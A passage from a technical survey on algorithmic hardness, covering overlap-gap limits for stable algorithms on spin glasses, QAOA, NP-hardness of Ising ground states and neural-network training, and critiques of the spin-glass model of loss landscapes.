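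| 0.8 | −0.176 | −0.304 |
| 0.9 | −0.089 | −0.431 |
| 0.97 | 0.010 | −0.551 |
| 1 | 0.032 | −0.629 |

Where the rate is negative, there are almost certainly no such pairs, so two configurations below −1.15 in the same instance never have an overlap between 0.36 and 0.96. The rate only falls as c decreases, so the same range is forbidden for two correlated instances. For independent instances, every overlap above 0.36 is forbidden.

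The proof that stable algorithms fail when there is such a gap goes back to David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan. Suppose an algorithm reaches −1.15 on nearly every instance, and a small random change in the coefficients nearly always changes its output only slightly.

1. Run it on one instance and keep the output.
2. Replace a small random share of the coefficients with new draws and run it again. Repeat until no original coefficient is left. If the algorithm uses random numbers, use the same ones every time.
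3. Track the overlap of each new output with the first one. It starts at 1. At the end the two instances are independent, so it must be below 0.36.
4. Because each replacement moves the output only slightly, the overlap cannot jump across the range from 0.36 to 0.96, and at some stage it lies inside.
5. At that stage, two correlated instances have configurations below −1.15 at a forbidden overlap. Such a pair almost certainly does not exist.

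The algorithm must therefore be unstable or fail to reach an energy of −1.15 on some instances along the way. For p = 10, the gap first appears at an energy of −1.061, near an overlap of 0.78, so this argument limits stable algorithms to about 90% of the optimum.

Gradient descent and Langevin dynamics are stable when their running time does not grow with N, and so is message passing with a fixed number of rounds. They succeed on the SK model because no gap separates its near-optimal configurations.

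### Trees of instances and the exact limit

The two-instance argument often fails to rule out stable algorithms that would do better than the known ones. Mints and Anschuetz (2026), in *The Quantum Overlap Gap Property and Algorithmic Hardness*, illustrate this with random graphs on n vertices in which each pair of vertices is joined with probability ½. The largest group of mutually joined vertices has about 2 log₂ n members, and the best known fast algorithm finds a group half that size. The gap between pairs of solutions rules out stable algorithms only above 1.71 log₂ n. Considering many solutions at once lowers this limit to log₂ n, the size the known algorithm reaches.

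For spin glasses, Brice Huang and Mark Sellke found the exact limit for stable algorithms by using a tree of correlated instances. They deform one instance part of the way, make several copies, deform each copy independently, and repeat. Three levels with ten branches each give a thousand instances. When a stable algorithm runs on two instances with a given correlation, the overlap between its outputs is nearly the same every time. The outputs therefore also form a tree, whose shape depends on the choice of branching points. A stable algorithm that reaches a given energy can thus produce a thousand configurations of that energy in a prescribed tree. Huang and Sellke proved that some of these trees do not exist below the algorithmic threshold, so stable algorithms cannot reach those energies.

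Subag's method shows why the limit is tight. At every step, a fixed fraction of the perpendicular directions have close to the lowest curvature, so the search can pick one of them at random. Two runs that share their path up to t = 0.4 and then choose independently end with an overlap of 0.4. Repeated branching produces trees of every shape at the algorithmic threshold.

Their theorem covers algorithms that are Lipschitz, meaning that changing the list of coefficients by a distance d moves the output by at most a constant times d. The probability that such an algorithm gets below the algorithmic threshold by any fixed margin is exponentially small in N. Auffinger and colleagues state the theorem only for energies of even degree, but Montanari's later account drops this restriction and so covers p = 3. The exact limit for Lipschitz algorithms on the spherical 3-spin model is therefore 98.5%.

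### Polynomials of low degree

Many fast algorithms are not Lipschitz, so researchers also study algorithms whose output coordinates are each a polynomial of degree at most D in the coefficients. Gradient descent and message passing with a fixed number of rounds are close to polynomials of fixed degree. A common heuristic treats polynomials of degree D as a stand-in for all algorithms that run in time about e^D, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

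Huang and Sellke apply the low-degree heuristic to pure spin glasses with ±1 variables and even p of at least 4. If the polynomial's degree grows more slowly than N, the probability that it finds a configuration with close to the ground-state energy tends to zero. Under the heuristic, finding one therefore takes time nearly exponential in N, comparable to trying every configuration. They also construct polynomials of degree proportional to N that find near-optimal configurations, so the result does not extend to degrees of that order.

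Earlier results of this type ruled out only polynomials that succeed almost always. The deformation argument needs the algorithm to succeed on all K instances along the path, and if it fails on most instances, the failure probabilities add up to more than 1 and give no useful bound. Huang and Sellke instead use the fact that successes on correlated instances are positively related. If the algorithm succeeds and stays stable with probability s, it does so along the whole path with probability at least about s^K. For s = 1% and K = 1,000 this is 10^(−2000), but the probability that the gap fails is of order e^(−cN), which is smaller still when N is large enough. K has to grow with the degree, so the argument stops working when the degree reaches order N.

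Researchers have not been able to combine this technique with the tree of instances, so the low-degree results apply only to energies where pairs or small groups of solutions already show a gap. Between those energies and the algorithmic threshold, only the Lipschitz theorem applies.

### Easy problems that have gaps

Random XORSAT, the parity-check problem discussed earlier, has an overlap gap, yet Gaussian elimination solves it. Any two solutions differ on a set of variables that includes an even number from each check. In a large random instance where every variable belongs to three checks and every check contains three variables, every non-empty set of this kind almost certainly contains at least a fixed fraction of the variables, so distinct solutions are far apart. Elimination succeeds despite this gap because it is unstable. Reversing a single parity, if the system stays solvable,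 changes the solution on a fixed fraction of the variables.

*Overlap Analysis of the Shortest Path Problem* (Koehler and Shin, 2025) examines a less expected case, a result of Li and Schramm about sparse random graphs in which each vertex has on average a multiple of log N neighbours. With high probability, the shortest paths between two given vertices in two correlated graphs of this kind are either the same or almost disjoint. No stable algorithm can therefore find shortest paths, although textbook methods such as Dijkstra's algorithm find them quickly.

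The gap disappears in a larger problem that Koehler and Shin consider, which is to find the tree that contains a shortest route from the starting vertex to every other vertex. This tree minimises the sum of all the distances. For two correlated graphs, the overlap between their trees falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the correlation decreases. The tree problem has no free-energy barrier, and local search solves it. The two problems differ because the tree is much larger than a single path. In a graph with a million vertices and about 28 neighbours each, a shortest path has only four or five edges, so losing one edge can change the whole path. The tree has 999,999 edges, so losing one barely changes it.

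An overlap gap is a property of a particular formulation of a problem, and an equivalent formulation may not have one. Nobody has found a reformulation that removes the gap from the p-spin model.

Huang and Sellke respond to the shortest-path example by considering how likely the gap is to be absent. In that problem, the probability is at most of order log log N / log N. With a constant of 1, this bound is still about 0.19 at N = 1,000,000. In the spin-glass models, the probability is exponentially small in N. They propose as a rule of thumb that if the gap is absent with probability f, algorithms may need time at least some power of 1/f.

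The rule gives an exponential time for spin glasses and almost no lower bound for shortest paths. It also fits the search for the largest clique (a set of vertices that are all joined to each other) in a random graph. There, f is about e^(−log² N) and the best known algorithms need about e^(log² N) operations, up to constants in the exponents.

The rule is a conjecture, and Huang and Sellke acknowledge XORSAT as an exception. The heuristic linking degree to running time does not always hold either. In XORSAT, all the parity checks can hold at once, so they form a consistent system of linear equations that elimination can solve. The p-spin energy with ±1 variables is also a list of parity checks, since each term is lowest when the product of its p spins has a particular sign. But these checks conflict and carry different weights, and elimination provides no way to choose which ones to violate.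 This is a reason to expect that algebra will not help with spin glasses, but it is not a proof. Mints and Anschuetz report a widespread belief that the limits from overlap gaps extend to all efficient classical algorithms, though XORSAT shows that this cannot be true of every problem with a gap.

### Quantum approximate optimisation

The quantum approximate optimisation algorithm (QAOA) starts with every spin in an equal superposition of its two values and applies a sequence of layers. Each layer shifts the phase of every configuration in proportion to its energy, then mixes configurations that differ in a single spin. Two adjustable angles per layer set the strengths of these operations. Measuring the spins at the end gives a configuration.

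Overlap gaps limit QAOA with a fixed number of layers as they limit classical algorithms, so the open question was how fast QAOA approaches that limit as the number of layers grows. Earlier formulas for its energy took about 4^(pL) operations for L layers and interactions of degree p, or about 10¹⁸ for p = 3 and ten layers. Boulebnane, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling of the QAOA into independent spin-boson systems*, proved that in the limit of infinitely many spins, each spin behaves as if it were coupled only to its own set of L oscillators. This made it feasible to compute the energy for degrees 2 to 17 at several tens of layers, and for degree 2 at up to 160 layers. At higher degrees, QAOA approached the algorithmic barrier more slowly and good angles were harder to find. The calculation gives only the energy, and producing a configuration with that energy still requires a quantum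 computer.

In the SK model, no gap blocks fast algorithms. According to a theorem in a 2026 OpenAI paper, which Herman and colleagues cite, the energy of QAOA with the best angles converges to the ground-state energy per spin as the number of layers grows, when N goes to infinity first. The theorem doesn't give a rate, but a numerical fit suggests that an error of ε per spin takes about ε^(−1.13) layers, or about 180 layers for an error of 0.01 if the prefactor is 1. Each layer uses on the order of N² two-spin operations. Even without the search for the angles, the total is then slightly more than the classical algorithm's N²/ε operations, so this count shows no sign of a quantum advantage on this problem.

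Mints and Anschuetz study problems in which the energy is quantum, so the solution is a quantum state instead of a list of spins. The usual overlap is not defined for two quantum states, so the gap argument needs a substitute built from measurement results. For a quantum version of max-cut in which each interaction involves k spins, they prove that for any fraction of the optimum there is a k at which stable quantum algorithms fail to reach that fraction. The k required depends on how stable the algorithm is, but a single k is enough for all algorithms that satisfy a stricter locality condition.

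QAOA with a constant number of layers therefore fails once k is large enough, and QAOA with up to a small multiple of log N layers fails at a larger k. The proof does not cover deeper circuits, where changing a single interaction can affect every spin.

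## Why exact minimisation is hard in the worst case

The known limits on algorithms for random instances apply only to stable algorithms. If P differs from NP, no fast algorithm, stable or not, can solve every instance exactly.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The usual way to prove that a problem is NP-hard is by reduction, which means rewriting any instance of a known NP-hard problem, in polynomial time, as an instance of the new one.

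### From maximum cut to a ground state

The maximum cut problem asks for a division of a graph's vertices into two groups that puts as many edges as possible between the groups. Take a pentagon with vertices 1 to 5 and one chord, from 1 to 3. Put a spin on each vertex, let its sign name the group, and define the energy

H(σ) = σ₁σ₂ + σ₂σ₃ + σ₃σ₄ + σ₄σ₅ + σ₅σ₁ + σ₁σ₃.

An edge between the groups contributes −1 and any other edge +1, so H is 6 minus twice the number of cut edges. At least one edge of the triangle 1-2-3 is uncut, because two of its three vertices must share a group, so at most five edges can be cut. The configuration with spins 1, 2 and 4 set to +1 and spins 3 and 5 set to −1 cuts five edges, so it is a ground state, with energy −4.

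A graph with M edges has a cut of at least K edges exactly when some configuration has energy M − 2K or lower. Writing down the energy takes one step per edge, so a fast algorithm for finding Ising ground states would also solve maximum cut, and with it every problem in NP. If P ≠ NP, no such algorithm exists. The reduction uses couplings of the same strength and sign, but it allows any graph and any number of spins.

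### Planar and three-dimensional lattices

The reduction above does not settle whether lattice spin glasses are hard, because a lattice is a very special graph. Francisco Barahona showed in *On the computational complexity of Ising spin glass models* (1982) that finding the ground state takes polynomial time on a finite two-dimensional lattice without a magnetic field, but is NP-hard on a three-dimensional lattice or on a two-dimensional one with a field. These results concern the worst case over all choices of couplings, as the lattice grows in a fixed dimension.

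The pentagon shows why planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges, are easier. The drawing has three regions: the triangle, the quadrilateral 1-3-4-5 and the outside, whose border is the pentagon. The triangle and the outside are frustrated, because no configuration satisfies every edge around them. A frustrated region has an odd number of unsatisfied edges on its border, and any other region has an even number. If one draws a short line across each unsatisfied edge, the lines join into paths that connect frustrated regions in pairs, and any closed loops only add energy.

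The path from the triangle to the outside that adds the least energy crosses one edge, either 1-2 or 2-3. One edge must therefore stay unsatisfied, which again gives an energy of −4. With many frustrated regions, the task is to pair them using paths that add the least total energy, where crossing an edge adds twice the strength of its coupling. This is the minimum-weight perfect matching problem, which has polynomial-time algorithms. A 1990 method by Shih, Wu and Kuo takes of order N^(3/2) log N steps for N spins, or about 10¹⁰ for a million spins if the constant factor is 1. Time and memory limited early programs to modest lattices. *Exact Ground States of Large Two-Dimensional Planar Ising Spin Glasses* (Pardella and Liers, 2008) presents a matching method for larger ones.

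A magnetic field destroys this structure because it acts like one extra spin linked to every other spin, and those links cannot all be drawn without crossings. In three dimensions, the unsatisfied couplings form surfaces instead of paths, so there are no endpoints to pair. Planarity also doesn't make the problem easy when each energy term multiplies three spins. *Optimizing glassy p-spin models* (2010) rewrites the three-dimensional problem, which is NP-hard, as a two-dimensional problem with three-spin terms, so the latter is NP-hard too.

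*Computational complexity of three-dimensional Ising spin glass* (Zhang and Kamenev, 2025) cites a sharper lower bound for the cubic lattice. It assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, takes time exponential in its number of variables. The worst-case time is then at least exponential in N^(2/3), the number of spins in one plane of the cube. A simple algorithm also takes time exponential in N^(2/3). It sweeps a plane through the lattice and stores, for every setting of the plane's spins, the lowest energy possible behind it.

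Typical instances can be far easier than this bound suggests. Zhang and Kamenev ran a D-Wave quantum annealer on random three-dimensional instances with up to 5,627 spins and identified the ground states with high probability. The effort grew like 2^(N/1000). At N = 5,627 that factor is about 50, whereas 2^(N^(2/3)) is about 10⁹⁵.

### Rough approximation is hard too

An algorithm that guarantees a nearly largest cut does not necessarily guarantee a nearly minimal energy. Goemans and Williamson's 1995 algorithm guarantees at least 87.8% of the largest possible cut. Suppose a graph has 10,000 edges and its largest cut has 5,100. If the energy is the number of uncut edges minus the number of cut edges, the ground-state energy is −200. The algorithm ensures only 4,478 cut edges, which gives an energy of +1,044. Assigning each vertex to one of the two groups at random gives a lower energy, of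 about zero.

In *On Non-Approximability for Quadratic Programs* (2005), Arora, Berger and colleagues proved that maximising a quadratic form over ±1 variables is hard in the worst case. The matrix is arbitrary except for its zero diagonal, so the problem is the same as minimising an Ising energy with arbitrary couplings. Each variable can take only two values, but the matrix can be arbitrarily large.

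The reduction starts from a problem in which each vertex of a graph needs one of R labels and each edge restricts the labels at its two ends. It is hard to distinguish instances where some labelling satisfies every edge from instances where no labelling satisfies more than a small fraction of the edges, and this fraction shrinks as R grows. The reduction encodes each vertex's label with at least 2^R spins.

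If R is a large constant, the new instance has polynomial size, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the optimum unless P = NP. The stronger limit mentioned earlier, a fraction 1/(log N)^γ for some constant γ > 0, requires R to grow like (log n)², where n is the size of the original problem. For n = 1,000, that means more than 10³⁰ spins. This result therefore needs a stronger assumption, that some problems in NP take more than n^(log³ n) steps. Montanari states it under P ≠ NP alone, but the original proof does not support that. The best guarantee Arora and colleagues report is a fraction of order 1/log N.

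### Training a network of three units

Training a neural network means choosing its weights to minimise the error on a set of examples. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest showed in the late 1980s that this is hard even for a network with two hidden units and one output unit, each of which compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. The number of units is fixed, but the number n of binary inputs grows, and the number of examples grows in proportion to n. Deciding whether any weights classify every example correctly is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time training algorithm would imply P = NP.

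The reduction starts from set splitting, the problem of deciding whether a finite set can be divided into two parts so that no subset in a given list lies entirely in one part. Blum and Rivest illustrate it with the set {1, 2, 3} and the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Each element becomes a negative training example with a single 1, giving (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). Each subset becomes a positive training example with a 1 for each of its members, giving (1,1,0) and (0,1,1). The origin is also a positive example.

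Each hidden unit corresponds to a plane, and the network must put all the positive points on the same side of both planes and cut off every negative point with at least one of them. Dividing the set into {1, 3} and {2} solves the splitting problem, and it also gives the planes:

- −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ = −½ cuts off (1,0,0) and (0,0,1).
- 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ = −½ cuts off (0,1,0).

All the positive points lie on the other side of both planes. Conversely, a plane that cut off the points for both 1 and 2 would also cut off their sum, (1,1,0), which must stay positive. The planes therefore always give a valid division. Six more examples in three extra dimensions prevent the output unit from combining the hidden units in any other way.

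Changing the network can make training possible in polynomial time. Blum and Rivest considered a version whose output unit computes the exclusive-or of the two hidden units, and training it is NP-complete if inputs can take three values. But a single threshold unit that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs can classify any data that this network can, and linear programming trains it in polynomial time. With 100 original inputs, the single unit needs about 5,000 inputs.

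### One hidden layer of ReLUs

Modern networks mostly use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output max(0, w·x + b) for an input x, weights w and bias b. How hard it is to train one hidden layer of ReLUs with a single output depends on which quantities are fixed. The following table combines results from *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2020) and *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023). The number of data points is not fixed in any row, and the hardness results assume only P ≠ NP.

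| Input dimension | Number of ReLUs | Target error | Deciding whether some weights reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | Zero | Polynomial time |
| Grows | 1 | Any | NP-hard |
| Grows | Fixed, at least 2 | Zero | NP-hard |
| Fixed, at least 2 | Grows | Zero | NP-hard |
| Fixed | Fixed | Any | Polynomial time |
| Any | At least the number of data points | Zero | Always possible, unless equal inputs have different labels |

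A single ReLU is easy to fit exactly because each data point gives a linear condition. A point with a positive label y requires w·x + b = y, and a point with label zero requires w·x + b ≤ 0. When no exact fit exists, minimising the error requires choosing which points to leave on the flat part of the ReLU, and the problem becomes NP-hard.

An algorithm that Raman Arora and others published in 2018 finds the best fit for a network of k ReLUs by trying every way the ReLUs can split the data and every choice of sign for their outgoing weights. Each ReLU is active on one side of a hyperplane, and hyperplanes can split D data points in d dimensions in only about D^d ways. Only the signs of the outgoing weights need to be tried, because max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) for positive c, so their sizes can be moved into the incoming weights. Once the splits and signs are chosen, the output is linear in the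 remaining weights, so finding the best fit is a convex problem. There are about 2^k D^(dk) combinations to try, which is polynomial in D when d and k are fixed. For ten ReLUs and 1,000 points in the plane, that is about 10⁶³ combinations.

Froese and Hertrich showed that the number of ReLUs, k, cannot be removed entirely from the exponent of the running time, even in two dimensions. Their reduction starts from a logical formula in which exactly one of the three variables in every clause must be true. Four ReLUs together can form a levee, a long straight ridge of height 1 with zero on either side. The data points force the network to build one levee for each variable and each clause, each with only two or three possible directions. The direction of a variable's levee encodes true or false, and the direction of a clause's levee encodes which of its variables is true. Extra points with label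 1 lie where a clause's levee would cross a variable's, and exactly one of the two levees must pass over each point.

A formula with five variables and three clauses becomes the problem of fitting 279 data points with 32 ReLUs. The same data would be easy to fit with 279 ReLUs.

Froese and Hertrich also proved that, for four ReLUs, the exponent of D in the running time must grow at least in proportion to the dimension d, assuming the exponential time hypothesis.

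### Approximate training

When reaching zero error is hard, approximating the lowest error within any factor is also hard. For example, an algorithm that guaranteed at most a thousand times the lowest error would have to reach zero whenever zero is possible. This argument does not apply to a single ReLU, because an efficient algorithm can recognise when an exact fit exists. But Goel and colleagues proved that, for m points in n dimensions, approximating a single ReLU's lowest squared error is NP-hard even within a factor that grows faster than any power of log(nm).

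An additive error guarantee is easier to achieve. Goel and colleagues limited the lengths of the inputs and weights to 1 and gave an algorithm for a single ReLU that gets within ε of the lowest average squared error in time 2^(O(1/ε²)), times a polynomial in n and m. For any fixed ε the time is polynomial, but it grows steeply as ε shrinks. If the constant in the exponent is 1, the exponential factor is about 10³⁰ at ε = 0.1 and 10¹²⁰ at ε = 0.05.

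They also proved that no algorithm can improve on the 1/ε² in the exponent of the running time for all ε, assuming that finding unusually dense parts of a graph takes exponential time even approximately. This assumption is new and stronger than P ≠ NP. If some network of k ReLUs fits the data exactly, the exponent improves to about 1/ε, up to logarithms. Under a variant of the exponential time hypothesis, this is also the best possible exponent for every fixed k ≥ 2.

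### Exact training and polynomial equations

Rescaling can reduce each outgoing weight to a sign because each ReLU feeds one output. If a ReLU feeds two outputs, rescaling can fix the size of only one outgoing weight. The other still multiplies unknown incoming weights, so fitting the data means solving polynomial equations instead of linear ones.

The class ∃ℝ (the existential theory of the reals) contains the problems that can be reduced in polynomial time to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It contains all of NP and lies within PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers believe that ∃ℝ is larger than NP. A problem is ∃ℝ-complete if it is in ∃ℝ and is as hard as any other problem in the class.

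Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow were the first to prove that exact training is ∃ℝ-complete, in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021). Their networks had linear units and a pattern of connections chosen to make training difficult. The same networks would have been easy to train if successive layers had been fully connected.

*Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich et al., 2022) proves that exact training is ∃ℝ-complete even for networks with two inputs, two outputs and one fully connected layer of ReLUs, with a target error of zero and only 13 different labels. The number of ReLUs grows with the number of data points. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves this problem, and if NP ≠ ∃ℝ, the problem also lies outside NP. With one output, the problem is only NP-complete.

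Some instances of neural network training have whole-number data but reach zero error only with irrational weights, so no finite decimal expansion gives an exact solution. For non-algebraic activation functions, such as sigmoids, *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) notes that the problem might be undecidable.

Computers store weights with finitely many digits, and this changes the classification. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Why ReLU?*, allowed only weights whose number of bits is at most a fixed polynomial in the size of the instance. Training deep ReLU networks is then NP-complete; it is in NP because an algorithm can check proposed weights in polynomial time. With polynomial activation functions, training is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. Squaring roughly doubles the number of digits at each layer, so 30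 layers turn the number 3 into one with about 500 million digits. The proof uses an unusual loss function that depends on a single bit of such a number.

### Networks that an algorithm can train optimally

*New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026, the full version of a 2023 conference paper) extends polynomial-time training to ReLU networks with several hidden layers and several outputs, as long as each hidden neuron feeds exactly one other neuron. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of the data when the size of the network is fixed.

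The method again tries all splits of the data. A deeper neuron's boundary is not a single hyperplane, because the neuron receives a nonlinear function of the input. But that function is linear on any group of data points that activate the same earlier neurons, so the algorithm can list the splits group by group. With n inputs and w hidden and output neurons, there are up to 2^w groups, and the total time is |D|^(O(n·w·2^w)) for |D| data points. For two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output, the exponent is 128 if the constant is 1, so 100 data points would take 10²⁵⁶ steps. The result therefore separates classes of problems but does not give a practical way to train networks.

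Any ReLU network can be converted into one that meets the condition by replacing each neuron that feeds several others with a separate copy for each of them, starting from the last hidden layer. A network with three hidden layers of ten neurons and one output grows to 10 + 100 + 1,000 hidden neurons. The larger network can compute every function the original can, so its lowest training error is no higher. But its weights may not correspond to any weights of the original, and Brand and colleagues leave open whether every ReLU network of fixed size has a polynomial-time training algorithm.

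Exact training was already known to be easy for networks of linear units that are either fixed in size or fully connected. Brand and colleagues extended this to linear networks that have an "untangling", which assigns nodes to separate blocks, one for each input and each output, so that an edge links an input's block to an output's block whenever a path leads from that input to that output. Each such edge controls one input-output coefficient independently of the rest, so training becomes ordinary least squares.

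Every network with a single output has an untangling, but a network in which two inputs reach two outputs through one hidden neuron does not, because that neuron can belong to only one block. Deciding whether an architecture has an untangling is NP-hard, but takes linear time when the number of hidden neurons is fixed.

Choosing the smallest adequate architecture is also hard. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that minimising the number of hidden neurons is NP-hard for every fixed input and output dimension.

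### Hard instances and high barriers

None of these proofs uses the height of a barrier, and hardness and barriers can occur separately. For example, Gillman and Randall's slow Markov chains run on planar lattices with four well-separated frustrated squares. Four squares can be paired in only three ways, so a matching algorithm finds the ground state almost immediately, but local dynamics at low temperature takes time exponential in the side length of the lattice.

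By contrast, finding the ground state of the three-dimensional lattice is NP-hard, even though the sweeping path described earlier reaches it through barriers of at most order N^(2/3).

NP-hardness also does not imply anything about how common the hard instances are. The network reductions build data sets that encode logical formulas, and they keep the number of neurons well below the number of data points. Practitioners often train networks large enough to fit all their data, and the last row of the table covers this case. Such a network always has a global minimum with zero error, but that alone does not guarantee that gradient descent will find it.

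Minimising the training error is also a narrower task than learning. Goel and colleagues point to an earlier algorithm that learns a single ReLU in time 2^(O(1/ε)), which is less than their lower bound of 2^(1/ε²) for minimising the training error. The algorithm can be faster because it may return a predictor that is not a ReLU.

The NP-hardness theorems rule out fast algorithms only if P ≠ NP, which was still an open question in early December 2026. The exponential lower bounds for Langevin and Glauber dynamics hold whether or not P ≠ NP. If P = NP, spin-glass ground states could be found in polynomial time, but those dynamics would still be exponentially slow.

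## Whether neural-network losses behave like spin glasses

The hardness proofs for training don't show how hard it is to train a network on ordinary data. Random energy functions might be a better guide. Choromanska and colleagues argued in 2015 that, under a list of assumptions, the loss of a ReLU network with H layers of weights is the energy of a spherical p-spin model with p = H. The loss would then also have a threshold energy, layers of critical points below it, and barriers around its deep minima.

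### From paths to spins

A ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, so a network's output is a sum over paths from the inputs to the output. For two inputs, two hidden units and one output unit, ignoring the ReLU on the output, the sum is

x₁w₁₁a₁v₁ + x₁w₁₂a₂v₂ + x₂w₂₁a₁v₁ + x₂w₂₂a₂v₂.

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to hidden unit j, vⱼ is the weight from that unit to the output, and aⱼ is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not.

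In a larger network, each path contributes the product of its input, its H weights and a factor that is 1 only if every unit along it is active. Let Ψ be the number of paths. Choromanska and colleagues turn this sum into a spin glass in five steps:

1. They give every path its own input, an independent standard Gaussian number.
2. They assume that every path is active with the same probability, independently of the inputs. Averaging then replaces all the activity factors by one constant.
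3. They assume that the network is so redundant that Λ = Ψ^(1/H) distinct weight values can reproduce its predictions.
4. They assume that these values are spread evenly over the connections, so that every ordered product of H values occurs on exactly one path.
5. They fix the sum of the squares of the Λ values.

The small network has four paths and two layers of weights, so Λ is 2. Up to a constant factor, its output becomes

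G₁₁u₁² + G₁₂u₁u₂ + G₂₁u₂u₁ + G₂₂u₂²,

with independent Gaussian coefficients. The original network had six weights and two random inputs. The model has two weights and four random coefficients.

The last step relates the loss to the output. For the absolute error, Choromanska and colleagues set the labels to plus or minus S, the largest output the network can produce, so the error is S minus the output when the label is positive and S plus the output when it is negative. For the hinge loss, they treat whether an example has nonzero loss as another independent random event. In both cases the loss is a constant plus a multiple of the output. The sign of the label doesn't matter because the coefficients are symmetric about zero.

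Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step, ends in the band between the threshold and the ground state, at minima almost as good as the global one. But the band widens with depth. At p = 100, the threshold energy is only 73% of the ground-state energy, so a network with a hundred layers of weights, trained on the absolute error, would still have about 27% of its initial loss at the threshold.

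### Which assumptions real networks break

The independent inputs in step 1 change the problem most. A network with 100 inputs and 500 hidden units has 50,000 paths, but only 100 different numbers enter them. The first weight on a path belongs to a connection from one particular input, so suppose that each coefficient in the model depended only on the first weight. The energy would then factor into

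(Σ Gᵢuᵢ) (Σ uⱼ)^(H−1).

This function depends on only two combinations of the weights, so it cannot have exponentially many separate minima. The model is rugged because it gives every path its own input.

If the paths in a ReLU network share their inputs and one averages only over the activations, the network becomes a linear network times a constant. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* proves, under an independence assumption taken from the spin-glass work, that every local minimum of a deep network's expected loss is global and every other critical point is a saddle. The spin-glass model rests on similar assumptions but has many local minima that are not global. The proof partly answers a question from Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015), *Open Problem*, about whether some of the assumptions could be dropped.

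The assumption that activations are independent also fails in trained networks. In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2021) measured how often each unit was active. If activations were independent with a common probability, the share of 10,000 inputs that activate a unit would differ between units by only about half a percentage point. Among ReLU networks, the spread was narrow only in a fully connected network with random weights and Gaussian inputs. It was large in all the trained networks.

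The derivation assumes more redundancy than the evidence supports. Choromanska and colleagues cite work in which up to 95% of a network's weights were redundant. For the network with 100 inputs and 500 hidden units, which has 50,500 weights, Λ is 224, so the derivation needs more than 99.5% of the weights to be redundant. In their test, they restricted every weight to one of three values and lost less than 2.5% in accuracy. But the training procedure could choose which connection received which value, while in the spin glass the positions are fixed and only the values vary.

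The assumption that weights are spread evenly conflicts with the layered structure of a network. Every path takes one weight from each layer, so two weights from the same layer never multiply each other, whereas the spin glass contains every product, including squares such as u₁². Choromanska and colleagues allow some unevenness, but if the products' frequencies are even only to within a factor of 2, their bound guarantees a correlation of only 0.25 between the two outputs.

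The spherical constraint is the mildest assumption. Baskerville and colleagues compare it to weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights.

### A thousand runs at each size

Choromanska and colleagues tested the analogy by simulation. They ran SGD from 1,000 random starts on spherical spin glasses with 25 to 500 variables. They also trained networks with one hidden layer of 25, 50, 100, 250 or 500 units, 1,000 of each size, on MNIST images of handwritten digits reduced to 10 by 10 pixels.

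In both experiments, the final losses varied less as the size grew. Small systems often ended in poor minima, while the energies of large spin glasses clustered near the threshold. The researchers also computed the Hessian of some trained networks with up to 100 hidden units. After they set tiny eigenvalues to zero, the loss curved downward in at most about 1% of directions, so SGD had not stopped at high-index saddles.

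These results are weak evidence for the mapping. A network with one hidden layer has two layers of weights, so the corresponding spin glass has p = 2. That landscape is not rugged, and the band between its threshold and its ground state has zero width. The network experiments therefore could not test the layered structure of minima and saddles, which exists only when p is at least 3.

The comparison also mixes two quantities, since the theory is about the training loss but the published distributions for networks show test losses. The researchers rescaled these losses with a fitted curve to make networks of different sizes comparable. Many large random systems vary less as they grow, whether or not they have a rugged landscape.

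### Whether the global minimum is worth finding

Choromanska and colleagues also claimed that the global minimum is irrelevant in practice because it "often leads to overfitting". Their evidence is the correlation between training and test loss across the 1,000 runs at each size:

| Hidden units | Correlation between training and test loss |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.60 |
| 250 | 0.53 |
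| 500 | 0.41 |

The correlation between training and test loss falls from 0.76 to 0.41 but stays positive, so even in the largest networks a lower training loss tended to go with a lower test loss. The narrower range of training losses could also explain the fall. If test loss is a multiple of training loss plus noise, the correlation falls by this much when the spread of training losses shrinks by a factor of 2.6 relative to the noise.

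The experiment has no data on the global minimum, since nobody knew whether any run had reached it. Later work on larger networks changed the question, because such networks often reach a training loss of almost zero, the lowest possible value. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) studies *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data almost perfectly while its test accuracy is no better than chance, and only much later starts to generalise. Two points with nearly minimal training loss can therefore have very different test accuracy. This supports the view that minimising training loss is not enough for good generalisation, but does not show that minimising it is harmful.

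### Other activation functions and real Hessians

Baskerville and colleagues extend the mapping beyond ReLUs. They approximate any well-behaved activation function with straight line segments and assume each unit uses a randomly chosen segment. The loss then becomes the same p-spin energy plus a fixed polynomial of lower degree that depends on the activation function. They also allow several outputs and the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification.

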